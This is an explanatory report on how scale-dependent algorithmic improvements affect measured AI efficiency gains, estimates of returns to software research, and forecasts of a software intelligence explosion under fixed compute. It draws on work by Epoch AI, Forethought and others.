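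Faster measured progress would make the correction less important. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess for Epoch AI, the same research inputs give returns of 2.1 before the correction and 1.65 after it. Ho writes that raising the yearly rate from threefold to tenfold should increase estimates of $r$ several-fold, but under this method they only about double, because $r$ depends on the logarithm of yearly progress. He also notes that the tenfold rate may not apply to earlier years, before post-training became so important.

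Some published values of $r$ already allow for scale. Forethought starts from 1.4 and adjusts it step by step:

| Adjustment | Returns afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting value from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after pretraining | 4 |
| No growth in experiment compute | 3 |
| No growth in the scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Ideas become harder to find as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

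The fifth row corrects for scale. Forethought reasons that researchers may have found easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, and that these would stop if the scale stayed fixed. For computer vision, Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months. OpenAI found a doubling time of 16 months by tracking the compute needed for one fixed level of performance, which leaves out gains that appear only in larger runs. Forethought therefore multiplies the returns by 9/16, or 0.56. The growth-accounting example multiplies them by 0.53, so applying both corrections would count nearly the same effect twice.

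(The final 1.2 also measures something broader than training efficiency. In that model, software doubles when an improvement is worth as much to research as running twice as many copies of an AI system. It shouldn't be compared directly with the 1.4.)

Cunningham and colleagues show that the ratio method, which uses $g_A/g_R$ to measure returns, is exact only when $A$ grows at a constant rate, and they consider the historical record smooth enough to use it. If that smoothness comes mainly from the steady rise in compute, a ratio calculated over a few years depends heavily on whether those years included the arrival of the Transformer.

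### The case for keeping one multiplier

A single number can still be adequate for comparing models with similar budgets. If the gain from a new method grows by 26 percent with every tenfold increase in compute, as in Tian and colleagues' formula for mixture-of-experts models, and frontier compute grows 4.1-fold in a year, then treating the gain as constant causes an error of about 15 percent. Estimates of yearly progress range from threefold to twentyfold, so this error is hardly noticeable.

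For this purpose, $A$ should be the multiplier at the current frontier, measured against current algorithms. The Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM then does not make $A$ vary with the compute budget, because the Transformer's gain over itself is exactly 1 at every budget. Only new changes in slope can make $A$ vary.

The modified equation confirms this. Effective compute, measured in LSTM operations, is proportional to

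$$I\,C^{1+\gamma} = \left(I^{1/(1+\gamma)}\,C\right)^{1+\gamma}$$

The expression in brackets is again a multiplier times compute. Separability holds again when modern operations are the unit, as long as $\gamma$ stays the same.

However, the change of unit also affects the growth rate. The yearly 1.63 corresponds to a $\gamma$ of about 0.35. New ideas that are worth a factor of 1.74 in LSTM operations therefore reduce the compute a modern developer needs by a factor of only $1.74^{1/1.35}$, or about 1.5. With the full correction, the returns in modern units are about 0.55 instead of 0.74. A forecaster who starts from today's frontier but uses a growth rate measured against old algorithms mixes units and overestimates the rate of progress.

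A multiplier taken from the frontier can also be badly wrong for smaller runs. The fitted curves imply that applying the Transformer's gain over the LSTM at the 2023 frontier to a model trained with $10^{18}$ FLOPs would overstate that model's effective compute by a factor of 40.

If research and compute both keep growing at their past rates, the ordinary model can still extrapolate total progress correctly, because the scale effect then adds the same amount every year. Forethought's 2026 notes on scale dependence similarly describe scale dependence as only weak evidence against inferring the scale of future algorithmic progress from the past. The division between ideas and compute matters once the growth rate of either changes.

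### Training compute in recent models

Ho argues in Epoch AI's 2026 review that existing models overstate the returns to research. He says they attribute software progress to research effort alone, or to research effort and experiment compute, and that none explicitly includes growth in training compute as a source. This fairly describes the equations above, although Forethought had already roughly allowed for growth in training compute in its value of $r$.

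Cunningham and colleagues give the most explicit treatment. In their basic model, algorithmic efficiency and a fixed amount of training compute together determine capability, and more capable AI systems help improve the algorithms. In an extension, AI raises economic output, which pays for more training compute, so compute accumulates as a separate stock.

They ask when this loop would make progress accelerate without any growth in outside inputs. The condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

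$$\text{returns to research} \times \varepsilon_R \times \varepsilon_A > 1$$

Here the elasticity $\varepsilon_R$ is the percentage change in research effort caused by a 1 percent increase in AI capability, and the elasticity $\varepsilon_A$ is the percentage change in AI capability caused by a 1 percent increase in algorithmic efficiency.

The assumption of scale invariance enters through $\varepsilon_A$. How capability responds to algorithms alone is hard to measure, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that it responds equally to algorithms and compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores, and find that it rises by about 6.5 points when the logarithm of compute rises by 1. With returns of 1, the condition holds if each point on the index raises research effort by more than about 15 percent. Their rough estimate for the recent past is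 at most 9 percent.

They acknowledge that scale-dependent algorithms would break this equality. In the modified equation, the logarithm of effective compute rises by $1+\gamma$ when the logarithm of compute rises by 1, but by only 1 when the logarithm of $I$ rises by 1. With $\gamma = 0.35$, the index would therefore rise by 4.8 points for ideas instead of 6.5. Combined with the fully corrected returns of 0.56, this raises the threshold from 15 to about 37 percent. That is an upper estimate, because it subtracts the whole scale effect for every year. Measuring algorithmic efficiency at several levels of compute could test the equality, and Cunningham and colleagues list such measurements among the data they would like to have.

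In an appendix they compare the ordinary model, in which capability equals $A \times C$, with an extreme alternative:

$$\text{capability} = \min(A,C) \times C$$

Suppose compute, $C$, is 100 in suitable units. Raising the level of algorithms, $A$, from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising $A$ further to 1,000 adds no capability, because there is too little compute to make use of the better algorithms. If compute then also rises to 1,000, capability rises a hundredfold, to 1,000,000.

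This alternative is much stricter than the modified equation, in which a new idea always helps by the same factor at a given budget. It also goes well beyond the measurements. When compute is the limit, the gain over a fixed older algorithm would rise tenfold with every tenfold increase in compute, while the LSTM and Transformer fits give a 2.4-fold rise. Cunningham and colleagues present this alternative only as an extreme case. But they also write that the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues show conclusively that the ordinary model is wrong. Those experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters and one disputed LSTM baseline, which is too little evidence for so strong a claim.

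They suggest another reason past algorithms may have favoured large runs. Developers expected their budgets to grow, so they had reason to look for methods that work well at large scale. They had little incentive to look for methods that required far more compute than they had, and could not have tested them. With a fixed budget, researchers might instead look for ways to make small runs more efficient, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. It would mean that $\gamma$ depends partly on how fast developers expect compute to grow, so a value estimated while budgets were rising fourfold a year might not hold once budgets stopped rising.

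## Finding scale-dependent improvements with small experiments

Developers who expect larger budgets still have to choose among new methods with the compute they have now. A method can save far more compute in larger runs and still be visibly better in a tiny experiment. People often confuse the claim that an improvement saves more compute at scale with the claim that researchers can recognize it only at scale.

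The Transformer is an example. On the curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues, a Transformer trained with $10^{15}$ FLOPs matches an LSTM trained with about six times as many. (An LSTM trained with $10^{15}$ FLOPs uses 3.7 times as many as the Transformer that matches it.) The "Retro" Transformer, which lacks the later component changes, has about the same lead. These figures are slight extrapolations, because the runs used to fit the curves start at $10^{16}$ FLOPs. Gundlach and colleagues themselves report a gain of 7.9 at the loss that a Transformer reaches with about $10^{15}$ FLOPs. The fitted curves cross only near $10^{13}$ FLOPs, which a modern chip can perform in about a hundredth of a second. A small run was therefore enough to show that the Transformer was better, though one small run couldn't have shown how far its lead would grow.

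More compute does make discovery easier. Forethought points out that even a badly built Transformer would now clearly beat an LSTM. Suppose an early Transformer had wasted nine-tenths of its compute. On the same curves, an LSTM would have needed only a quarter as much compute to match that Transformer at $10^{15}$ FLOPs, and researchers might have dropped the idea. To match it at $10^{20}$ FLOPs, an LSTM would have needed 22 times as much compute.

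### Methods that change places

Some methods perform worse than their alternatives at small scale but better at large scale. In the speech experiments by Droppo and Elibol, the LSTM was better at small sizes, but the Transformer improved faster. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues compared ten network designs and found that the best one could change with scale. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some algorithms may hurt small models but help large ones, and that a researcher testing at one small size would reject them.

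Other methods help in small runs, but their gains shrink at larger scales. Strict filtering of a fixed pool of text is probably one example. Wen and colleagues disagree with Qiu and colleagues about whether the gains from newer optimizers such as Muon also shrink. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) describes a later large-scale study in which Muon and SOAP both still beat AdamW, and concludes that the size of their advantage depends strongly on how researchers run the comparison. Short runs can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues report that the ranking of optimizers often changed during training.

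*How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), a survey, lists further designs that scale badly. Performer, which replaces attention with a cheaper approximation, scaled inconsistently, and ALBERT, which reuses parameters in several layers, showed a negative trend. The survey advises developers to test how a design scales instead of how it performs at one size.

A developer who adopts a method whose gains fade with scale will probably find out in the next larger run, but one who rejects a method that improves with scale may never test it in a run large enough to show its value. The historical record therefore probably includes too few methods that improve with scale, and nobody can tell how many are missing.

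### Estimating slopes from a series of runs

To find out how a gain changes with compute, developers fit a curve to each method's well-tuned runs at several sizes, then check it against a larger run that they left out of the fit.

Finding scale-dependent improvements with small experiments often goes wrong. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) quotes an earlier paper's complaint that "insights from small-scale experiments often fail to transfer to resource-intensive production systems". Three of the four researchers work at Meta, so the complaint has some support from inside a large laboratory, though it doesn't establish how many ideas fail or why. *Small-Scale Experiments* also cites a survey that found scaling laws unreliable when they were based on models with 100 million parameters or fewer.

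Lourie and colleagues blame poor tuning for much of the trouble. They fitted scaling laws to Transformers with 4 to 34 million parameters, checked them on models with 67 and 134 million, and tested them on one with 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 16 they couldn't estimate one reliably, and with 64 the law appeared but extrapolated poorly to larger models. They needed 256 combinations to get an accurate law. How they counted parameters made little difference.

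Small models need the most thorough search. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore have a 28 percent chance of getting that close with the smaller model and 73 percent with the larger one. A margin of 0.1 bits per character is still fairly wide. At about four characters per token, it equals nearly 0.3 in the loss used here, while an error of 0.04 in the LSTM's loss was enough to change the historical total about sevenfold in one direction and tenfold in the other.

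A limited hyperparameter search raises the measured loss of small models more than that of large ones, so the fitted slope comes out too steep. If one method is harder to tune at small sizes than another, it may be mistaken for a late-improving method. This is a further reason for caution about the LSTM and Transformer slopes, because Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates per size, for only 5 percent of the recommended training length, and kept most other settings fixed. Lourie and colleagues' result concerns Transformers, so it doesn't show which of the two slopes a limited search would affect more.

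### What a series costs

A thorough search at small sizes still takes little compute by the standards of a large laboratory. Suppose a developer trains models with 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, with 256 combinations of settings at each size. The 1,024 runs take about $5 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs, or 0.4 percent of one run at the 2023 level of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$. The 34-million-parameter runs account for three-quarters of this. Testing the same 256 combinations at 268 million parameters would take about $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, around 17 percent of the 2023 run. Comparing two methods doubles these amounts.

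Training takes longer than the FLOP counts suggest, because small models use chips inefficiently, but the time is still modest. Lourie and colleagues could train their smallest models in under an hour on one GPU, and Gundlach and colleagues needed about 12 hours on eight older GPUs for each full series.

Developers can avoid repeating the search at every size by defining the settings so that their best values stay the same as the network gets wider. In *μpscaling small models* (2026), settings tuned on a narrow GPT-2 carried over to a model ten times as wide. This saves a lot of compute when it works, but a new method may need its own rule, as the experiments with Muon showed.

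### How an error in the slope grows

Suppose a developer measures the gain from a new method at $C_1$ and $C_2$ FLOPs and extends the trend to a large run of $C_*$. If the measurement at $C_1$ is exact, an error in the logarithm of the gain at $C_2$ grows by the factor

$$m = \frac{\ln(C_*/C_1)}{\ln(C_2/C_1)}$$

For example, suppose the new method has a gain of 0.9 at $10^{18}$ FLOPs, which makes it worse than the old one, and a gain of 1 at $10^{20}$. The gain rises by 11 percent with every hundredfold increase in compute, so it should be 1.37 at $10^{26}$ FLOPs. On the Transformer curve, however, an error of 0.01 in the loss at $10^{20}$ FLOPs changes the measured gain by about 9 percent. Because $m$ is 4 here, the extrapolated gain could be anywhere from 0.96 to 1.97. The developer can't tell whether the method would waste a little compute or save nearly half.

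A larger test run helps less than one might expect:

| Larger test run | Error in its loss | Predicted gain at $10^{26}$ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{20}$ FLOPs | 0.01 | 0.96–1.97 |
| $10^{22}$ FLOPs | 0.01 | 1.04–1.81 |
| $10^{22}$ FLOPs | 0.005 | 1.19–1.58 |

We assume the middle measurement lies on the same trend, so the central prediction is 1.37 in every row. The run at $10^{22}$ FLOPs halves $m$, but the same error in loss corresponds to more compute at that scale. The improvement comes mostly from measuring the loss more precisely, which should be easier in larger models if they are less sensitive to their settings.

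Many useful gains are small enough for this to matter. Dario Amodei has written that frontier companies regularly find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. At $10^{22}$ FLOPs on the same curve, a multiplier of 1.2 lowers the loss by only 0.013.

Lourie and colleagues therefore trust qualitative conclusions, such as which of two methods benefits more from size, more than a predicted loss. They tested this approach on whether a Transformer should normalize before or after each attention step. Normalizing beforehand worked better as the models grew, as the field had concluded after years of experience with larger models. The test is encouraging, but they already knew the answer. They also expect research on training data to need different techniques.

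No series of runs can rule out a change in the trend beyond its largest run. If a method works only once a model is capable enough, as may be true of reinforcement learning, smaller runs could show no trend at all.

### The compute behind known innovations

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the training compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

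| Innovation | Compute used in its experiments (FLOPs) |
|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a tokenizer | $9.0 \times 10^{18}$ |
| AdamW | $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Transformer | $4.0 \times 10^{19}$ |
| RMSNorm | $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ |
| FlashAttention | $6.2 \times 10^{20}$ |
| ZeRO, a way to spread training across chips | negligible |

About half of the 36 innovations could have been developed with no more training compute than GPT-2 used, and about half with no more hardware capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Nine needed almost no training compute, often because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently. Some of these nine still needed many chips. ZeRO, for example, used hardware with a capacity of about $5 \times 10^{16}$ operations per second, equal to about fifty H100s, because it is a method for coordinating many chips.

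The table shows no sign that innovations with larger gains took more compute to develop. The Transformer has by far the largest gain of these innovations in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, but its experiments used less than a third as much compute as those for RMSNorm, which had a gain of 1.09.

Barnett's counts leave out failed ideas, preliminary trials, the earlier research each paper built on, and many later tests of whether an innovation still worked in larger models. Finding and confirming an innovation therefore took more compute than Barnett counted, perhaps much more. But researchers tend to use whatever compute they have, so they may have used more than they needed. The survey covers only methods that open developers adopted and described, and proprietary methods might have needed larger experiments.

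Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, compute use grew 2.53-fold a year (95 percent interval: 1.86 to 3.38). If that growth continues, the median would reach $10^{24}$ FLOPs by 2028. Cheaper chips explain only part of the growth, because compute per dollar rose about 1.3-fold a year.

### Did the largest advances need large experiments?

Josephson (2025), who worked on the study by Sanderson and colleagues, argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that scale-dependent improvements needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. He attributes perhaps 99 percent of the historical efficiency gain to methods that help mainly in large runs. If he is right, laboratories with little compute will miss the most valuable ideas, and AI systems doing research would face the same obstacle.

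Part of his evidence is that some methods appeared only in the largest models. This shows the scale at which developers found a method useful, but somebody may have discovered it at a different scale. His example of DeepSeek-V3 has the same weakness. Its developers trained it with 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Llama 3.1 405B took 31 million on faster chips, and he notes that DeepSeek-V3's most valuable methods work best at large scale. This is evidence of how much the methods help large models, but not of how large the first successful experiments were.

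Josephson also posted the essay on the forum LessWrong, as *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, and one commenter there made this objection in detail. According to the commenter, researchers first demonstrated the three largest advances the essay discusses (the Transformer, mixture-of-experts designs and multi-query attention) with about $10^{19}$ FLOPs or less, roughly seven orders of magnitude below a frontier run in 2025. Barnett's total of $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs for all the Transformer experiments is consistent with this.

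The commenter argues that small experiments can be useful even when a gain varies with scale, as long as its growth is predictable. Multi-query attention is an easy case because an engineer can calculate how much memory it saves in a large model without training anything. Its failure to lower the loss in Sanderson and colleagues' small models therefore has little bearing on whether small experiments could have revealed its value.

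Another reply is that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from runs a thousand times smaller. This is good evidence that a developer can extrapolate the loss of one well-understood method. Choosing between an established method and a new one is harder, because the developer has to predict a small difference between two loss curves and has a shorter record of results for the new method.

Tom Davidson, an AI strategy researcher, had made a similar argument before Josephson's essay. He observed that progress had not slowed even though few developers could afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory might now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. Such an experiment could be large enough to reveal a scale-dependent gain while still being far smaller than a full training run.

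The Transformer partly supports his view. On Epoch AI's trend line for notable models, a typical training run in 2017 took about $3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs. The larger Transformer in the original paper took $2.3 \times 10^{19}$, which was a lot for its time. But the fitted curves suggest that its inventors could have seen its advantage with far less compute. The evidence that large budgets made these advances more valuable is much stronger than the evidence that researchers needed large budgets to find them.

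That conclusion may not extend to newer methods. The commenter concedes that large single advances are probably easier to spot than typical ones, and that current labs' unpublished methods may be much less predictable from small runs.

### Whether labour can replace experiment compute

If small experiments are enough to find scale-dependent improvements, additional researchers can make better use of a fixed supply of chips by choosing experiments carefully and running many of them. But if experiments have to grow with frontier models, additional researchers will mostly wait for compute. Economists describe how easily labour can substitute for compute using the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. When labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, firms raise their ratio of compute to labour by $\sigma$ percent. The two inputs are substitutes if $\sigma$ is above 1 and complements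 if it is below 1.

Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ from the staff numbers, wages and computing costs of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year, and tried two versions of the research input:

| What researchers need | Estimated $\sigma$ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 2.58 | 0.34 |
| Experiments near the size of frontier models | −0.10 | 0.18 |

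The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions. If labour and compute start with equal weight, ten times the labour with the same compute raises research effort 4.6-fold when $\sigma$ is 2.58, but doesn't raise it at all when $\sigma$ is zero.

In the second version, the number of experiments is

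$$E = x\,\frac{K_{\text{research}}}{K_{\text{training}}}$$

where $K_{\text{research}}$ is research compute and $K_{\text{training}}$ is training compute. The factor $x$ represents extrapolation. If researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousand times smaller than the frontier, $x$ is 1,000. Whitfill and Wu point out that a constant $x$ doesn't affect the estimate of $\sigma$. Small experiments then make research cheaper, but every tenfold increase in frontier compute still makes each experiment ten times as expensive.

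We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant for every firm in every year. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so the close fit ($R^2$ of 0.98) is only weak evidence for the second version. As evidence against the first version, they note that controlling for training compute changes the estimate enormously, which shouldn't happen if that version were correct. But their assumption about research compute could also explain this change.

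Scale dependence matters here because it affects how large an informative experiment has to be. Suppose its size must grow as frontier compute to the power $s$:

$$E \propto \frac{K_{\text{research}}}{K_{\text{training}}^{\,s}}$$

If every gain were scale-invariant, and researchers knew this, a small run would be as informative as a large one, so $s$ would be 0 and the first version would be right. If gains changed unpredictably with scale, researchers would have to keep their experiments within a fixed distance of the frontier, so $s$ would be 1 and the second version would be right.

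Gains that follow a regular trend are an intermediate case. If the smallest run stays the same size, the largest test run has to grow as frontier compute to the power $1/m$ to keep the error factor $m$ constant. With $m = 2$, a hundredfold increase in frontier compute requires a tenfold larger test run, so $s$ is 0.5.

Compute used for the innovations in Barnett's survey grew 2.53-fold a year while training compute for notable models grew 4.1-fold, which corresponds to an $s$ of roughly 0.66, or 0.44 to 0.86 across his interval. That would make both of Whitfill and Wu's versions too extreme, but the evidence is only suggestive. The survey leaves out innovations that needed almost no compute and later tests at scale, and it measures the compute researchers used instead of what they needed. Laboratories could provide much better evidence by publishing the size of the experiments behind each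 decision to adopt or reject a method.

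## Software progress when training compute is held fixed

If AI systems take over AI research, the number of researchers could grow very quickly while the number of chips hardly changes. Some forecasters expect software to improve much faster than before if this happens. Better AI systems would find better algorithms, which would make the next systems better still. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls this a software feedback loop and warns that it might not sustain itself. Forecasters use the term "software intelligence explosion" for the case where the loop does sustain itself and progress speeds up dramatically.

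Whether this could happen depends partly on the returns to software R&D and on how many improvements automated researchers could still find. The usual estimates of those returns are too high if they count gains from larger training runs as the researchers' work. Past researchers made their discoveries while training compute grew about fourfold a year, so we can't directly infer from their record what they would have achieved with fixed compute.

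A developer with a fixed number of chips can still enlarge its training runs by diverting compute from experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments. With that split, a developer could make its largest run ten times as large by giving up experiments. On the fitted curves for LSTMs and Transformers, this would multiply the Transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM by 2.4. But the developer could make this tenfold increase only once, whereas training compute grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023.

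### The argument for slower progress

The case for a slowdown has four steps:

1. Most of the past efficiency gain came from a few ideas that save more compute in larger runs.
2. Part of that gain appeared only because developers kept enlarging their runs after they had adopted the ideas.
3. When training compute stops growing, this part of the gain stops growing too.
4. Past rates of progress therefore overstate what researchers could achieve with fixed compute.

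Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute from energy, chip supply or regulation may substantially slow algorithmic progress. Anson Ho makes a similar argument in Epoch AI's 2026 review. He now thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before he looked into the subject, but he doesn't think limits on compute rule one out.

Even if the claim about a few ideas is right, holding compute fixed would remove much less of the gain than the often-quoted 88 percent. Growth in compute accounts for only about 19 to 45 percent of the reconstructed logarithmic gain, depending on the compute budget used to estimate the Transformer's contribution. Progress at fixed compute would therefore have been between a fifth and a half slower, which is consistent with the halving times of 13 months at $10^{18}$ FLOPs and 7 months at the frontier.

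Predicting a much larger slowdown also requires assuming that researchers won't find anything else like the Transformer, which accounts for nearly all the progress behind the 13-month figure.

The argument matters most for forecasts that apply past rates of efficiency improvement to a world with a fixed stock of chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that training compute can grow another 10,000-fold and that efficiency will keep improving 3-fold for every 4.5-fold increase in compute, as it has in the past. That gives an 835-fold efficiency gain, which the forecast rounds to 1,000. The calculation is reasonable if compute grows that much. But if part of the past improvement came from scale-dependent ideas, a forecaster can't assume the same efficiency gain without the growth in compute.

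### Finding another large idea

Fixing compute stops old ideas from becoming more valuable, but it doesn't make new ones less valuable, because a new method would bring its gain at the size of today's training runs rather than the size at which researchers tested older ideas. If researchers had discovered the Transformer only in 2023, they would have gained the whole factor of 352 at once. Forethought's notes on scale dependence describe a hypothetical algorithm that saves a factor of 3 now but would save a factor of 100 if researchers discovered it later, when runs are larger.

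It is very hard to estimate how often such ideas turn up. When MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the reconstruction, posted a summary of it online, readers drew opposite conclusions. One thought it made a software-only explosion unlikely, or at least slow. Another replied that if two changes in scaling had produced 91 percent of the progress (the first version's figure), nobody could know what a third would do. Someone also pointed out that the remaining improvements already seem to show diminishing returns.

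One of the two advances, better allocation of compute, mostly corrected a mistaken rule, so the sample is only one large invention in eleven years. If such inventions arrive at random, the 95 percent confidence interval for their rate runs from one every four centuries to one every two years.

Ho doubts that large improvements at fixed compute are easy to find, because researchers would probably have found them already. But he accepts that a huge workforce of very capable AI systems might find what people have missed.

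Forethought's notes suggest another possibility, that algorithmic improvements lie in separate pools, each useful only above a certain level of compute. Researchers would then gradually explore a pool once enough of them could afford runs of that size. Ho gives two examples that fit this account. Reasoning training and learning from human feedback would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, but became important for models around the size of GPT-4.

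On this view, past discoveries are weaker evidence about future ones, so an explosion could be less or more likely than we would estimate from the historical rate. Forethought's notes suggest that automated researchers with runs of $10^{32}$ FLOPs might find many methods that don't help at $10^{27}$. The notes compare this to the human brain, which is largely an enlarged primate brain yet can do many calculations that no other primate's can, and to organizations, where organizing 10,000 people well probably brings greater gains than organizing 10. These analogies make it plausible that larger scale leaves more room for improvement, but they don't show how much.

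The pools also don't clearly help if compute is already fixed, because no new pool opens. Further progress then depends on how thoroughly researchers have explored the latest one. They would have more left to find if compute were frozen soon after a rapid increase than if it had already been at the same level for years.

### Data and the progress of 2025

Gains from better training data may depend less on larger training runs. Ho suggests that developers might achieve an explosion just by building better reinforcement-learning environments, the sets of tasks and automatic checks that models practise on. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish this from filtering pretraining text, which they expect to bring only a one-time gain. They think AI systems could help design and produce data for later training. If so, the supply of good data would grow with the number of automated researchers.

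These improvements could still depend on scale. The gain from filtering a fixed pool of text seems to shrink as compute grows, and reinforcement learning may need a capable base model. Forethought's notes explain that this dependence on the base model is hard to test because reinforcement learning is probably valuable mainly for helping a model with tasks unlike those it practised, and nobody has proposed a clear public measure of that ability.

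According to Epoch AI's February 2026 review, capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. That is difficult to explain if progress comes mainly from running old ideas at larger scale. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, so developers had more compute for experiments and for generating data. The improvement is therefore evidence that software can progress without much larger training runs, but not that it can progress as fast without more chips.

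### Three cases at a fixed budget

Suppose a developer's largest run stays at $10^{26}$ FLOPs while automated researchers do as much research as the field would normally do in ten years. The gain depends on what is left to find:

- **Only constant gains remain.** In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the scale-invariant improvements brought a factor of 2.6 in about six years, or 17 percent a year. Ten years' worth of research at that pace gives a gain of 4.9.
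- **Researchers find one steeper exponent.** Suppose a new method's exponent exceeds the Transformer's by 39 percent, as the Transformer's exceeds the LSTM's, and the two methods break even at $10^{20}$ FLOPs. For a new model with budget $B$, the gain is $(B/10^{20})^{0.39}$.
- **No large ideas remain, and small ones run out.** The first year's worth of research again brings 17 percent, but each further year's worth brings a fifth less than the one before, measured in logarithms. The gain is 2.0 after ten years' worth and can never exceed 2.2.

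| Case | Gain at $10^{20}$ FLOPs | Gain at $10^{24}$ | Gain at $10^{26}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant gains only | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| One steeper exponent, by itself | 1 | 36 | 210 |
| Small ideas run out | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

At the 2024 estimate of threefold progress a year, a 210-fold gain equals almost five years of progress. The developer would get it all at once, as soon as the method worked in a full-sized run. With compute fixed, the gain would then stop growing. If compute instead rose 4.1-fold a year, the gain from the same method would grow by 73 percent a year without any further discovery.

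A steeper exponent does not by itself guarantee a large gain, and the figure of 210 depends heavily on the assumed exponent and break-even point. If the methods broke even at $10^{23}$ FLOPs, the gain at $10^{26}$ would be only 15. With the original break-even point but an exponent only 5 percent larger than the old one, as with Chen and colleagues' network that becomes deeper during training, the gain would be about 2.

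The size of the fixed budget matters only when the exponent is steeper. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes the same point about capability scores.

A METR test from July 2026, described by Cunningham and colleagues, provides some evidence on how quickly small improvements run out. AI agents tried to speed up nanoGPT training, a task on which human contributors' labour costs about \$2,500 for each 1 percent of speed-up. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars. This resembles the third case. However, the agents' curve comes from a single run, and the plateau may reflect the limits of those agents more than a shortage of ideas.

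### The general case against compute bottlenecks

Tom Davidson gives a broader reply in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He considers the objection that research needs experiments, experiments need chips, and extra researchers therefore soon stop helping. Economists can express this with a standard production function:

$$Y = \left[\tfrac12 K^{\rho} + \tfrac12 L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

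Here $Y$ is the speed of software progress, $K$ is compute and $L$ is research labour, each equal to 1 today. The parameter $\rho$ describes how well labour can replace compute, and the elasticity of substitution is $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$. If $\rho$ is negative and compute stays at 1, even unlimited labour can't raise the speed above $2^{-1/\rho}$. This limit is about 6 times today's speed for $\rho = -0.4$, a value estimated for American manufacturing, and 32 times for $\rho = -0.2$.

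Davidson defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. How much faster research would have to go depends on its normal pace, which is where scale dependence comes in:

| Normal yearly gain | Years of normal progress needed | Lowest $\rho$ that allows it in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold, Ho's best guess | 5 | −0.43 |
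| 3-fold, the 2024 estimate | 10.5 | −0.29 |
| 1.9-fold, a 13-month halving time | 18 | −0.24 |
| 1.17-fold, constant gains only | 72 | −0.16 |

These are minimum requirements, because they assume unlimited researchers and ideas that never become harder to find. Davidson thinks $\rho$ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. Even at the lower end of that range, the formula allows an explosion with a 13-month halving time. It rules one out if only the constant gains continue, because research would have to go 72 times as fast and the limit is 32 times.

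He gives several reasons to expect a higher $\rho$ than in manufacturing. The economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, while an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Over longer periods, firms reorganize production around whatever is plentiful, and fast AI systems might do that in days or weeks. Finally, developers need only one way to improve AI without using much compute, such as better data, better-designed experiments or software that helps a finished model use tools.

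Scale dependence weakens two of his other arguments. He points out that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a lab with fixed chips can run more experiments. But if the gain is much larger at the frontier, the compute needed for small experiments falls by a much smaller factor. On the fitted curves, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM at $10^{18}$ FLOPs is about a fortieth of its gain at the 2023 frontier.

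Davidson also observes that progress didn't slow over the past decade, even though the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, which left room for fewer experiments close to frontier size. However, larger runs may have kept measured progress high by increasing the gains from older ideas, so new discoveries could have slowed without measured progress visibly slowing.

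He and Ho disagree more about the arguments than about the probability. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that an explosion happens despite compute bottlenecks, while Ho, who expects strong bottlenecks, gives about a 15 percent chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

### Limits on training runs and hardware

A cap on the size of training runs becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because developers can get more from a run of the permitted size. Forethought's notes discuss a proposed international agreement with a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOPs. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, and partly for that reason it would also prohibit research into better algorithms. If much of the past gain came from larger runs, the cap would stay effective for longer and the case for prohibiting the research would be weaker.

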